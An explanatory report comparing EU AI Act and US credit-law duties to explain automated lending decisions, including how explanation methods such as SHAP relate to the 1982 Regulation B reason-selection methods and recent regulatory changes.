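The explanation duties in the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive mostly concern decisions about individuals. The AI Act also regulates how companies design and document the systems behind those decisions. Most of its duties fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and either sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work. If the bank in the loan example bought its scoring system, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the bank built the system itself, it is both.

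The duties to explain apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in certain regulated products (Annex I) and systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European federation, notes in *New application dates high risk AI system rules* that systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk.

### Who owes what to whom

| Provision | The duty | Kind of rule |
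|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | The provider documents the system for the authorities | Content, with some process |
| Article 13(1) | The provider designs the system so that deployers can interpret its output | Outcome |
| Article 13(2) and (3) | The provider gives deployers instructions for use | Content, plus an outcome (the instructions must be clear and correct) |
| Article 14 | The provider designs the system so that people can oversee it | Outcome |
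| Article 86 | The deployer explains its decision to the affected person | Outcome and content |

None of these provisions specifies a method. Articles 13 and 14 come closest, because they regulate the design of the system itself, but they let the provider decide which design is good enough.

Article 13(1) requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately (*Article 13*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). "Interpret" could have a weak or a strong meaning here. On the weak reading, the bank's staff only need to know what a score of 540 means, say a 12% chance of default, which a vendor could show with a conversion table. On the strong reading, they also need to know why this applicant scored 540, which requires either a model that is interpretable by design or a post-hoc technique.

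Article 13(3) lists what the vendor's instructions must cover, including accuracy, known risks and the technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs. The vendor must also describe the system's capacity to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a vendor whose system has no such capacity could argue that it has nothing to describe. The list requires the vendor to disclose what it built, but any duty to build an explanation tool has to come from Article 13(1) or Article 14.

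Article 14 requires the provider to make it possible for the people who supervise the system, such as the bank's loan officers, to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, interpret its output correctly and override it. The article mentions taking the available interpretation tools and methods into account, but doesn't name any. The override requirement favours the strong reading of "interpret", since a loan officer who sees only a number and its meaning has little basis for overriding it.

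Article 11 requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance to the authorities. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, including the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them. The provider must also assess which technical measures deployers need to interpret the outputs. This last requirement resembles a process rule, because the provider must record an answer but the annex doesn't prescribe one. The applicant has no right to see this file.

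Article 86 is the only one of these provisions that gives the applicant herself a right. According to *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, she can ask for an explanation if the bank's decision meets three conditions:

- The bank took it on the basis of output from a system listed in Annex III, other than one used in critical infrastructure.
- It has legal effects or affects her similarly significantly.
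- She considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The first condition is easier to meet than the GDPR's, because the decision does not have to be "solely" automated. The third depends on the applicant's own view of the impact. If her case meets all three, the bank owes her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

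The bank might write, "Our system scored you at 540 and we refuse applications below 580." This truthfully describes the system's role and arguably the main element of the decision, but it omits income and debt. Whether it is enough depends on what "meaningful" means. Sovrano and colleagues read the article as enabling people to exercise further rights, such as contesting the decision, and Recital 171 of the Act supports this reading. The CJEU relied on a similar purpose when it interpreted "meaningful information" in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, so a letter that gives only the score and the cutoff would probably be insufficient.

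### A gap between the provider's duty and the deployer's

The bank depends on the vendor for the information it has to explain, as it does with scores from a credit agency. But the Act's wording doesn't quite require the vendor to supply whatever the bank needs for its letter to the applicant. Article 13(1) ties the appropriate type and degree of transparency to the duties in Section 3 of the same chapter, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. A vendor could therefore argue that it only has to help the bank use the score, and that explaining the score to applicants is the bank's responsibility.

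The bank could reasonably reply that using a system "appropriately" presumably includes using it lawfully, and that a bank that cannot explain its refusals would break Article 86 each time an entitled applicant asked for an explanation. No court has decided between these arguments, so here too a careful bank would settle the point by contract.

The duty to inform regulators is stricter. In July 2026 the EU gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, the power to order companies under its supervision to explain their AI systems. The AI Office supervises systems that run on a general-purpose AI model from the same corporate group, along with AI in very large online platforms and search engines. A company that answers its requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information faces a fine. Article 86 doesn't explicitly ban misleading the applicant, so a court would have to derive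 a ban from the word "meaningful".

### Which duties apply now

The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. A week earlier, the EU's legislators postponed the first three sections of Chapter III through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). This law is separate from the pending proposal to amend the GDPR. The postponed sections contain the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the duties in Articles 11, 13 and 14. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products that Annex I covers.

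Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone. *Article 113* on artificialintelligenceact.eu contains the amended timetable, and the site's page on Article 86 lists 2 August 2026 as the date the right takes effect. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, also shows the general start date as unchanged in its *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). On paper, the bank must therefore give applicants an explanation sixteen months before the vendor has to give the bank any information.

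It is doubtful that the right can operate this early. Article 86 covers a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III". Article 6 makes listed systems high-risk and exempts those that pose no significant risk, but most of it does not apply until December 2027. Until then, nobody can say with confidence which listed systems are high-risk in law. One could argue, however, that the list alone identifies the systems, and that the legislators would have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to.

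Article 111(2), which the Omnibus rewrote, creates a bigger obstacle. For high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before the new start date, the Act applies to "operators", a term that includes deployers, only if the design changes significantly after that date. Every scoring system that banks use today falls under this rule, so an applicant refused in December 2026 probably cannot rely on Article 86, whatever the classification rules mean.

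The same provision could limit the right for years after 2027. A bank that keeps its old scoring system unchanged could argue that Article 86 still doesn't apply. Systems intended for public authorities have a deadline of 2 August 2030, but private lenders' systems have no such deadline. Under the recitals, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system can go on selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements. This gives vendors a reason to launch before December 2027 and then leave the design unchanged.

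A court could, however, conclude that the legislators meant the grace period to spare companies from re-engineering old products, not to deprive applicants of an explanation. The recital on the grace period discusses product requirements and certification, and says that a provider must comply after a significant redesign. It doesn't mention the rights of affected people. Reading the grace period this way would suit the purpose of Article 86, but it is hard to reconcile with the words "this Regulation shall apply".

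### Does Article 86 cover credit scoring?

Even when the Article 86 right is fully in operation, borrowers may have to rely on another law. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* argues that the Consumer Credit Directive takes over, because Article 86(3) applies the right "only to the extent that" other EU law does not provide it. Sovrano and colleagues, by contrast, use credit scoring as their example of an Annex III system and list the Article 86 duty among those such systems face, without discussing Article 86(3).

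For an ordinary consumer loan, the directive seems to replace Article 86 in practice, because its right to an explanation covers nearly everything Article 86 offers. Article 86 may still add a little because it also covers the main elements of the final decision, while the directive concerns the creditworthiness assessment. If the bank refused the applicant partly because it had stopped lending in her region, she might need Article 86 to find out.

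But "to the extent that" requires a case-by-case comparison, and credit scoring is broader than consumer credit. Annex III covers systems that assess the creditworthiness of natural persons, whatever the loan is for. The directive covers only consumers and excludes mortgages. Suppose a self-employed plumber wants a loan for a van from a bank where an officer reads every file and often overrules the score. The directive doesn't apply because the loan is for business, and the GDPR's right probably doesn't either because the decision is not solely automated. Article 86 would then give the plumber the only right to an explanation under these three laws. The same goes for a mortgage applicant whose file a human genuinely reviews.

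### How the Act delegates the choice of method

The Act sets requirements and leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. Under Article 40, the Commission asks the European standards organisations, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that turn the requirements into specifications. The Commission checks each standard and publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. A provider may use a different technique, but then has to demonstrate compliance without that presumption.

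A standard could therefore have much of the effect of a method rule without any change to the Act. Suppose a standard required vendors to ship every credit model with SHAP and a specified background set. SHAP would still be optional in law, but a vendor that preferred counterfactuals would have to show for itself that they comply with the Act, and many vendors would not think this worth the effort.

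CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI has been working on a standard that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The standards are late, and the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union give the delay as a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The Omnibus tells the Commission to request further standards that would help companies comply with the AI Act and product safety law together, but it names no explanation method. A vendor designing a system for December 2027 therefore has to choose a technique before knowing whether a standard will favour it.

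Leaseurope reports that the Commission had proposed to make the start date for high-risk systems depend on the availability of supporting measures. The legislators preferred fixed dates. Companies therefore know when their duties begin, but the duties will begin even if the transparency standard is still missing. As a fallback, the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications" under Article 41. A provider who departs from these must show that its solution is at least equivalent.

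Article 40's presumption covers requirements such as those in Articles 11, 13 and 14, but not Article 86. The bank therefore cannot rely on a standard to show that its letter to the applicant is adequate, however closely the vendor followed the standard when it built the system. The Commission must issue guidelines on the provider's duties and the deployer's general ones, but not on Article 86. National authorities and courts, for the most part, will have to decide what "clear and meaningful" means.

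No outside body checks the vendor's choice before the system goes on sale, either. Among the systems in Annex III, only biometric ones currently involve independent conformity assessment bodies. The vendor of a credit model assesses its own compliance, and a market surveillance authority may examine the documentation later. In practice, the vendor chooses the technique, and the bank that has to sign the letter may have little say in it.

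### Ranking techniques against the Act

Sovrano and colleagues tried to work out which techniques would suit each provision. They took 30 surveys of the field, which together covered more than 100 methods, and kept the ten methods that at least ten of the surveys cited. They left out interpretable-by-design models used directly to make predictions, so a bank cannot use their ranking to decide whether a simple scorecard would be better than a complex model with SHAP.

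A legal expert on the team then read the Act's provisions and translated each into properties that an explanation must have. For Article 86, the team required that an explanation name every input that mattered and no others, stay stable when the input changes slightly, and be short. The team treated resistance to deliberate manipulation as a partial requirement and did not require the explanation to cover the model's whole rationale.

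Next, the researchers scored each method from 1 to 5 on every property. ChatGPT produced the first scores, and the researchers then checked them against the literature and ended up changing all of them. They grouped the properties into faithfulness, robustness and complexity, and calculated a weighted average within each group:

group score = Σ (λ × score) / Σ λ

Here λ is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for a partial one. The scores are rescaled so that 5 becomes 1, and a method's overall result is the average of its group scores. Methods that work at the wrong level or stage are excluded before scoring. For example, a method that only explains single decisions can't be used to document a whole system before it goes on sale.

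For Article 86, SHAP gets 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for complexity, which average to 0.80. The top three for each provision were:

| Provision | What the explanation must cover | Highest overall scores |
|---|---|---|
| Article 86 | One decision, afterwards | SHAP 0.80, Anchors 0.68, RuleSHAP 0.67 |
| Articles 13 and 14 | Single decisions and the whole system | SHAP 0.84, RuleSHAP 0.70, PDP 0.65 |
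| Article 11 and Annex IV | The whole system, beforehand | SHAP 0.76, RuleSHAP 0.73, PDP 0.70 |

Anchors finds a short if-then rule that is nearly always enough to produce the same prediction. RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to build a set of such rules. A partial dependence plot (PDP) charts how the average prediction changes as one input changes.

SHAP ranks first every time, but its lead under Article 86 depends on one contestable reading of the law. DiCE, a method that generates varied counterfactuals, scores 0.8 for faithfulness and 0.8 for complexity. The researchers gave it 1 out of 5 for stability, which lowers its robustness score to 0.4 and its overall score to 0.67. But Article 86 doesn't mention stability. If we remove that property and change nothing else, the formula gives DiCE 0.80, level with SHAP. The ranking held when the researchers varied the weights by up to 0.2, but they didn't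 remove any requirement altogether in that test.

There are good arguments for requiring stability. Two applicants with almost identical files should not receive unrelated reasons, and an applicant who asks twice should not get two different answers. But DiCE varies its counterfactuals on purpose, much as Wachter and colleagues suggested. Although the scoring treats this variation as a defect, it could help an applicant find a change she can make.

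SHAP's perfect scores for faithfulness apply to exact Shapley values, and Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that the usual approximations can be less faithful. The scores also don't determine which background set to use. Sovrano and colleagues say that the scores are a guide to promising techniques and do not prove compliance. They advise keeping SHAP results in the technical file and giving users simpler rules or examples. That is sensible as long as someone checks that the simpler version agrees with the file.

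### Do vague duties leave firms guessing?

The people who would have to apply these provisions are more concerned with knowing what counts as enough than with rankings. For *From Regulation to Interaction*, Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) interviewed eight experts in law, compliance and AI development between December 2024 and March 2025. A data engineer complained about the lack of clear guidance. A sales executive at a software company said the Act doesn't specify what counts as transparent or interpretable. Several feared that companies would respond with superficial explanations. The head of an AI training company predicted "easy but ineffective solutions to meet vague legal requirements".

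The same interviewee called tools like SHAP too technical for most end users, even though the ranking puts SHAP first for explanations to the public. Others said few companies have the in-house expertise to use such tools properly. If so, naming a technique in the Act would not be enough to produce good explanations, since many companies would struggle to use it.

Dhaini and colleagues approached 50 people but interviewed only eight, all based in Europe, and these participants were predicting how companies would behave under duties that did not yet apply. The interviews are good evidence that practitioners find the duties unclear, but they can't show how common box-ticking will be. The experts wanted explicit standards, rules for particular sectors and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out ways of complying under supervision. A regulator could provide all of these without making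 any explanation technique compulsory.

*The Role of Explainable AI in the Context of the AI Act* (2023) is the nearest thing to an explanation from inside the Commission of why the EU left the duties so open. Cecilia Panigutti and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, argued that the Act neither requires explanation techniques nor bans opaque models, and noted that the techniques were still being researched and had technical limitations. Dhaini and colleagues describe the paper's main example, AI that monitors students during exams, as showing how a system can meet the Act's aims on transparency and oversight even when its decisions aren't inherently interpretable. The paper was a scholarly analysis of the draft law, not an official statement of reasons. Its argument is still fair, because a technique that legislators wrote into the Act in 2024 would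 be difficult to remove if researchers later found it unreliable.

The Omnibus took a similar approach to providers' duty to have a plan for monitoring their systems after sale. The original Act required the Commission to impose a binding template for the plan. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, partly so that providers could adapt the plan to their own organisation.

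Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for CERRE, defend this style of lawmaking in general. They recommend that laws specify results and let companies choose the technology, with the detail left to regulators' guidance and industry standards, which are easier to update than legislation. They acknowledge that general rules can burden smaller firms more, and that a law sometimes has to be specific to stop firms from gaming it. General rules also work only if firms avoid a "checkbox" approach and regulators keep their guidance current. Amazon and Microsoft, which would both benefit from flexible rules, were among the CERRE members that supported the project, although the paper states that its views are the researchers' own.

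The paper's criticism that the Act locks in particular technologies is mainly about other provisions. Meyers and colleagues object to using training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into building a model, to decide which general-purpose models are subject to extra duties. They note that smaller models can now do things that used to require far more compute. They also think the Act assumes too simple a supply chain, in which one company provides a model, another builds a system on it and a third deploys the system.

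That second objection affects explanations, even though the explanation duties name no technology. Under the Act, information passes from provider to deployer to applicant. Meyers and colleagues point out that many products now combine several models and services from different companies. They compare this with EU telecoms law, whose 2002 definition of a communications service seemed neutral but turned out to exclude internet calls such as Skype's. For years, services that did the same job therefore had different duties.

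Suppose the bank's vendor builds its scoring system around a language model rented from another company. The vendor might not know why the model rated an applicant's bank statements as risky, and then it couldn't tell the bank. Article 25(4), as the Omnibus amended it, requires the vendor and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply with the Act. The benchmark is the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so the supplier doesn't have to offer explanations that nobody yet knows how to produce.

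## How did US credit law come to name methods without requiring them?

Lenders in the EU have to find their own technique for explaining a decision, without knowing whether a court or an authority will approve of the result. American lenders have had more guidance since 1982, when the Federal Reserve Board, which then wrote the detailed rules on credit discrimination, described two methods of choosing which reasons to give for a refusal. The Board required neither method and accepted any other that produced much the same results. The wording is still in force, but it is based on scorecards that give each factor its own points, and some lenders now use models that don't.

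### The duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 bans discrimination in lending. Congress first passed it to remedy discrimination against women, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a consumer advocacy group. Amendments in 1976 extended the ban to other grounds, such as race, and required lenders to give people reasons for an "adverse action". Adverse actions include refusing an application, closing an account, worsening its terms and declining to raise a credit limit. The lender's statement of reasons is called an adverse action notice.

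The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that took over these rules in 2011, summarised the reasons for the duty in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). Courts expected lenders to be less inclined to discriminate if they knew they would have to explain their decisions. Applicants would learn how to improve their chances and could correct any wrong information the lender had relied on. Congress also hoped the notices would make the credit market more competitive.

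Regulation B implements the Act. According to the *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, the rules apply whether a person or a scoring system judged the application. An American lender therefore can't avoid the duty by adding a loan officer to the process, as a European lender might under the GDPR. The rules also cover business credit, although the details of the notice depend on the size of the business. The self-employed plumber, who might have only Article 86 of the AI Act to rely on in the EU, would have a right to reasons in the United States.

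The lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. It must either give its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B expressly forbids giving her failure to reach the qualifying score as the reason, so the letter that gives only a score and a cutoff is insufficient here, as it probably would be under Article 86.

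As early as its proposal to implement the amendments, the Federal Reserve (1976) supplied a sample statement of reasons and said that lenders who used it would be in compliance. It also supplied a sample notice of applicants' rights, which lenders could reword as long as the language stayed substantially the same. Both provisions concerned the wording of the letter, not how a lender should work out which reasons to put in it.

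### The rulemaking of 1979 to 1982

A loan officer who denies an application after reading the file can usually name her reasons. The reasons are harder to identify when the lender uses a scorecard. An applicant who falls 15 points short could have gained those points on almost any factor, so the lender needs a way to decide which factors were the principal reasons for the denial.

Between 1979 and 1982 the Board consulted twice on how lenders that used credit scoring should make this choice. Each round drew about 300 comments. Lenders wanted flexibility, but consumers feared it would hide discrimination. A lender that can choose its method may be able to pick one that keeps an embarrassing factor out of the letter.

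The Board's 1982 interpretation gave lenders most of the latitude they wanted. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the current commentary on notices, preserves that latitude. Comment 9(b)(2)-5 states that the regulation does not require "any one method" of selecting reasons and describes two acceptable methods. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with a group's average and select the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below it. The group is either all applicants or only those whose totals were at or slightly above the pass mark. The comment also accepts any other method that "produces results substantially similar to either of these methods".

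The two named methods are a safe harbour, a way of complying that the authority accepts in advance but does not require. ECOA shields a lender from civil liability for anything it does in good faith in conformity with an official interpretation, and the commentary has that status. The final sentence is an equivalence clause, which extends acceptance to methods the Board had not thought of. A lender that relies on this clause takes more risk, because the commentary doesn't specify whether "substantially similar" means the same top reason, the same four reasons or the same order, or for what proportion of applicants the results have to match.

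The neighbouring comments govern the result. The notice must give the principal reasons, and the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. These are a content rule and an outcome rule, with faithfulness as the outcome. The lender must name the real factor even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repayment, as in the commentary's example of the age of a car. A lender that marks applicants down for their browser would therefore have to disclose this, whether or not it could justify the practice.

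The commentary sets a lower standard for intelligibility. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The CJEU would probably not accept that phrase as an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied.

The reasons a lender gives must also come from the stage of its process that led to the denial. If an applicant fails at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the scorecard. If she passes it and a loan officer then turns her down, they must come from what the officer reviewed. If her score falls in a grey band and an officer makes the final decision, they must come from both stages. A separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to disclose the factors that lowered her score at a credit agency, but the commentary states that disclosing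 them does not satisfy ECOA.

### Two methods, two answers

Suppose a lender's scorecard awards points on four factors, and an applicant needs 200 points to pass. Two of the factors are credit use, which is the share of an applicant's available credit that she has already borrowed, and enquiries, which are recent requests by lenders to see her credit report. One applicant scores 185, so the lender refuses her.

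| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Her gap | Average of all applicants | Her gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 70 | 78 | −8 | 105 | −35 |
| Credit use | 40 | 62 | −22 | 55 | −15 |
| Residence | 45 | 35 | +10 | 42 | +3 |
| Enquiries | 30 | 27 | +3 | 28 | +2 |
| Total | 185 | 202 | −17 | 230 | −45 |

The applicant falls furthest short on credit use (22 points) when compared with the people who only just passed, and on payment history (35 points) when compared with all applicants.

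The disagreement arises because people who barely pass also tend to have poor payment histories. They average 78 points on that factor, against 105 for all applicants, so her 70 is close to their score. She differs from them mainly in her credit use. If she raised it to their average, her total would be 207 and she would pass. Raising her payment history to their average would bring her total only to 193. Comparing her with people who barely pass is therefore probably more useful if she wants to know why she was rejected, though comparing her with all applicants gives her a better idea of how unusual her record is.

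In this case a lender could avoid the problem by reporting both factors, since the commentary doesn't require a ranking and neither comparison counts residence or enquiries against her. The choice of group matters more if the lender reports a single reason, or picks four factors out of thirty for the letter. The ban on omitting a principal reason is of limited help, because the commentary sets no threshold for what counts as principal. A lender could argue either way about whether payment history is a principal reason when she is 8 points below people who just passed.

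Consumers in 1982 therefore had reason to worry, though lenders' discretion has limits. A lender could pick the more flattering comparison for each applicant and still match a named method every time, and the comment doesn't expressly forbid this. But "method" suggests a procedure that the lender fixes in advance, and protection from liability depends on good faith.

### The same arithmetic as SHAP

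For a scorecard that only adds points, each of the Board's two methods gives exactly the same numbers as SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced 35 years later, when SHAP uses the same background set. The two methods differ only in that set, which is the group of applicants used for comparison.

In an additive score, each factor changes the total by the same amount whatever the other factors are, so the order in which SHAP adds them makes no difference. If sᵢ is the applicant's points for factor *i* and mᵢ is the background set's average points for it, her SHAP value is

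φᵢ = sᵢ − mᵢ

This is the gap the Board told lenders to calculate. SHAP gives −22 for credit use and −8 for payment history when the background set is people at or just above the pass mark, and −15 and −35 when it is all applicants. The gaps add up to the difference between her total and the group's, as SHAP values must.

A lender that applies SHAP to an additive scorecard, with either group as the background set, is therefore using one of the two named methods. If it used another background set, such as all approved applicants, it would have to rely on the equivalence clause. The 1982 text is also more precise in one respect than a law that only required Shapley values, because the Board specified whom to compare the applicant with.

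### A penalty that belongs to two factors

The equivalence no longer holds when factors interact. Suppose the lender adds a 40-point penalty that applies only when an applicant has recently opened a new account and her card balances are rising. Neither condition alone lowers the score. Another applicant has 215 points on the four original factors but meets both conditions, so her score falls to 175 and the lender refuses her.

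The scorecard assigns points only to the combination of the two flags, so we can't say how many points she lost for the new account alone. Because the Board's methods start from the applicant's points on each factor, the lender can't apply them to either flag.

If nobody in the background set has either flag, SHAP still attributes a loss of 20 points to each one. The first flag added to the calculation doesn't change the score, the second lowers it by 40 points, and SHAP averages over the two orders. Removing either flag would restore all 40 points, raising the applicant's score to 215 and getting her the loan. But she might conclude from the SHAP values that removing one would raise her score by only 20 points, to 195, which is still below the pass mark.

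The SHAP calculation is correct, but it divides a joint effect among the features and doesn't predict what changing one of them would achieve. A counterfactual explanation would suit this applicant better, since the lender could truthfully write that it would have approved her without the new account.

The equal split also depends on the background set. Suppose half the people in it have a new account, a tenth have rising balances, and none have both. Then 12 points are attributed to the new account and 28 to the rising balances, although both flags play the same role in the penalty.

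Because American notices list reasons without numbers, these shares matter mainly when the lender ranks the factors. If the applicant scored 25 points below average on payment history, SHAP would rank payment history above either flag, even though the flags together lowered her score by 40 points. If enough other factors also ranked above the flags, neither flag would appear in a list of four.

If there is only one such penalty, the lender can simply treat the pair as one factor worth −40 and use the Board's methods as before. The letter would then list the combination of a new account and rising balances, which is accurate and useful to her. This is much less practical for a large model, because a thousand variables make 499,500 pairs and can also interact in larger groups.

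SHAP matches the Board's methods wherever those methods work, but that doesn't automatically make its results "substantially similar" for such a model, because other techniques match them there too. A lender could measure a flag's effect by adding it to a typical file or by removing it from the applicant's own file. On an additive scorecard, both techniques give the same gaps as SHAP. For the 40-point penalty, however, adding one flag to a file with neither gives 0, removing one from the applicant's file gives 40, and SHAP gives 20. The 1982 benchmark gives no result for this case, so a lender can't use it to determine which of the three is right.

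A lender with an interacting model may still be complying with the law. The comment says that "various methods" will meet the requirements, so the lender can argue that its reasons accurately describe the factors its model used. But it lacks the certainty that the safe harbour gives a lender with a simple scorecard.

### What the CFPB expected of complex models

In May 2022, the CFPB concluded in Circular 2022-03 that lenders owe the same notice of refusal even when their models are too complex for them to identify the specific reasons. A lender can't defend itself by saying it doesn't understand its own technology, and it may not use a complex algorithm that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. The CJEU reached a similar view of complexity in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* three years later.

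The circular did not prescribe a type of model, but the outcome it required could still rule some models out. In an endnote, the CFPB wrote that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate their accuracy, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models". The research organisation FinRegLab has since tested how well lenders' explanation tools perform.

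In this circular, the CFPB quoted the commentary's requirements on accuracy but left out the comment on methods. It asked lenders to show that their explanations were true to the model, whereas the test under the equivalence clause is whether the reasons resemble those of a 1982 method. A lender can apply both tests to an additive scorecard with the same calculation, but can apply only the accuracy test to a model with interactions. The circular didn't specify how accurate an explanation must be.

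A second circular, 2023-03, concerned the sample forms, which contain a checklist of common reasons. In September 2023 the CFPB (2023) said that lenders using AI may not rely on this checklist when its reasons don't accurately or specifically identify why they refused someone. The Independent Community Bankers of America reported this to its members in *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials by lenders using AI* (2023). The circular largely restated Regulation B's appendix, which already warned lenders against ticking the closest available reason when it was not the factor they had used. A lender whose real reasons are missing from the form has to add them.

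### Reasons that nobody had tested

The CFPB's January 2025 *Supervisory Highlights* provides the most direct evidence of how lenders used this freedom. Its examiners looked at car lenders that used AI models, some of which had more than a thousand variables. The lenders had not done enough to ensure that their notices complied with the law, including in how they selected reasons when they refused a loan based on the model's score. They had also never validated that their selection process produced accurate results.

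Examiners directed the companies to test and validate their methods but didn't prescribe a technique or publish a pass mark for the tests. In response, the companies revised their policies and submitted reports on their validation work, which the examiners were still reviewing at the time of publication.

The examiners reported that the companies had not checked their reasons, but did not report that the reasons were wrong. It is unclear how common the problem was, because the CFPB uses the plural "institutions" to protect anonymity even when a finding concerns only one. Still, at least one supervised lender, under a duty almost fifty years old, had been telling people why it refused them without knowing whether its reasons were accurate. The freedom to choose a method had not, by itself, led the lender to check the one it chose.

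### The law since 2025

The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with other guidance. Its *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) gives three reasons: the agency wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance, it was cutting back its enforcement, and it thought that nobody had relied on the documents in a way that justified keeping them. The agency described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and said that it would not rely on the guidance during its review.

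The CFPB withdrew both circulars on credit refusals without specifically criticising either. *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), a catalogue entry by the consumer advocacy group NCLC, counts 67 withdrawn documents and says the CFPB's notice doesn't question the conclusions of any of them. That is slightly overstated, because a footnote in the notice criticises an opinion on bank fees.

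The withdrawal did not change what lenders owe applicants. Circulars are statements of policy and impose no legal requirements on outside parties, according to the CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars*. The duty comes from ECOA and Regulation B, and the commentary that interprets them was not among the documents withdrawn. State attorneys general and other federal regulators can also enforce federal consumer financial law.

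The withdrawal of Circular 2022-03 has a greater practical effect on lenders with complex models than on those with scorecards, because the statement that lenders must validate post-hoc explanations was in the circular's endnote. The CFPB repeated the statement in its report of the findings on car loans, which was not on the list of withdrawn documents but cited the endnote in support. The commentary on notices contains no explicit instruction to validate. An examiner or a court can still infer one, since a lender can hardly be confident that its reasons "accurately describe" the factors if it has never checked them. But the lender can now reply that the agency has withdrawn the circular.

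In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B itself. According to its own summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, it made three changes:

- It removed the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be unlawful because it disadvantaged a protected group.
- It narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying.
- It restricted special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups.

None of these relates to adverse action notices. The NCLC, which strongly opposes the rule, lists the notice provisions among those the CFPB did not change. The commentary as amended on 21 July 2026, the day the rule took effect, still contains the two methods and the equivalence clause in the same words.

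Opponents have asked courts to strike the rule down. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, and the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second case on 29 October, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026). Because the rule didn't change the notice provisions, neither case should affect what a lender must tell an applicant.

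The amendment could nevertheless make a notice less useful to its recipient. Suppose a lender truthfully tells an applicant that it refused her because of the age of her car, and she finds that this factor mostly excludes people of her ethnic background. Before July 2026, she could have argued under Regulation B that this effect alone made the practice unlawful unless the lender had a good enough business reason. The CFPB now interprets ECOA as requiring proof of intent. The NCLC points out that courts may reject this interpretation, and that some state laws and, for mortgages, federal housing law still allow claims based on effects.

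In a separate rule in May 2026, the CFPB removed the reasons for refusals from the data that lenders must report on small business loans. Each applicant can still obtain her own reasons, but regulators and researchers will not be able to use those reports to compare the reasons that different lenders give to similar businesses.

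## What do bank supervisors and medical regulators ask for?

An adverse action notice is for the applicant, who sees one decision and can't inspect the model behind it. Other explanation requirements serve bank supervisors, who want to know whether a bank understands its model well enough to rely on it for thousands of loans, and doctors, who have to decide whether to follow a computer's recommendation for one patient. Both can handle more technical explanations than most applicants can, so regulators could more easily specify a technique for them, but they mostly haven't. Bank supervisors mainly ask for a process, while the American medical rules combine an outcome test with lists of facts to disclose.

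### US guidance on model risk

Model risk is the danger that a bank loses money by relying on a model's output. Suppose a bank lends £10,000 to each of 10,000 people because its model predicts that 2% of them will default, but 6% do. The bank has 400 more bad loans than it planned for, worth £4 million before it recovers anything. Supervisors want someone at the bank to be able to notice such an error and find its cause, which is difficult if nobody understands the model.

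From 2011 until April 2026, the main American text on model risk was joint guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks. It was a process rule under which banks were to document, validate and monitor their models, using techniques they chose themselves. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, points out that much guidance of this kind requires explanations only implicitly. Under the 2011 text, for example, business staff were expected to be able to question a model's assumptions when its outputs didn't seem to make sense, which they could hardly do without some explanation of the model.

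A 2021 OCC booklet for bank examiners was more explicit. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that it defined explainability as the extent to which AI processes and outcomes are "reasonably understood by bank personnel". If a model was hard to evaluate, someone had to determine whether it was explainable enough for its use. The definition added a loosely worded outcome to the process.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced on 17 April that the agencies were rescinding their earlier guidance. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the booklet and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models were also rescinded.

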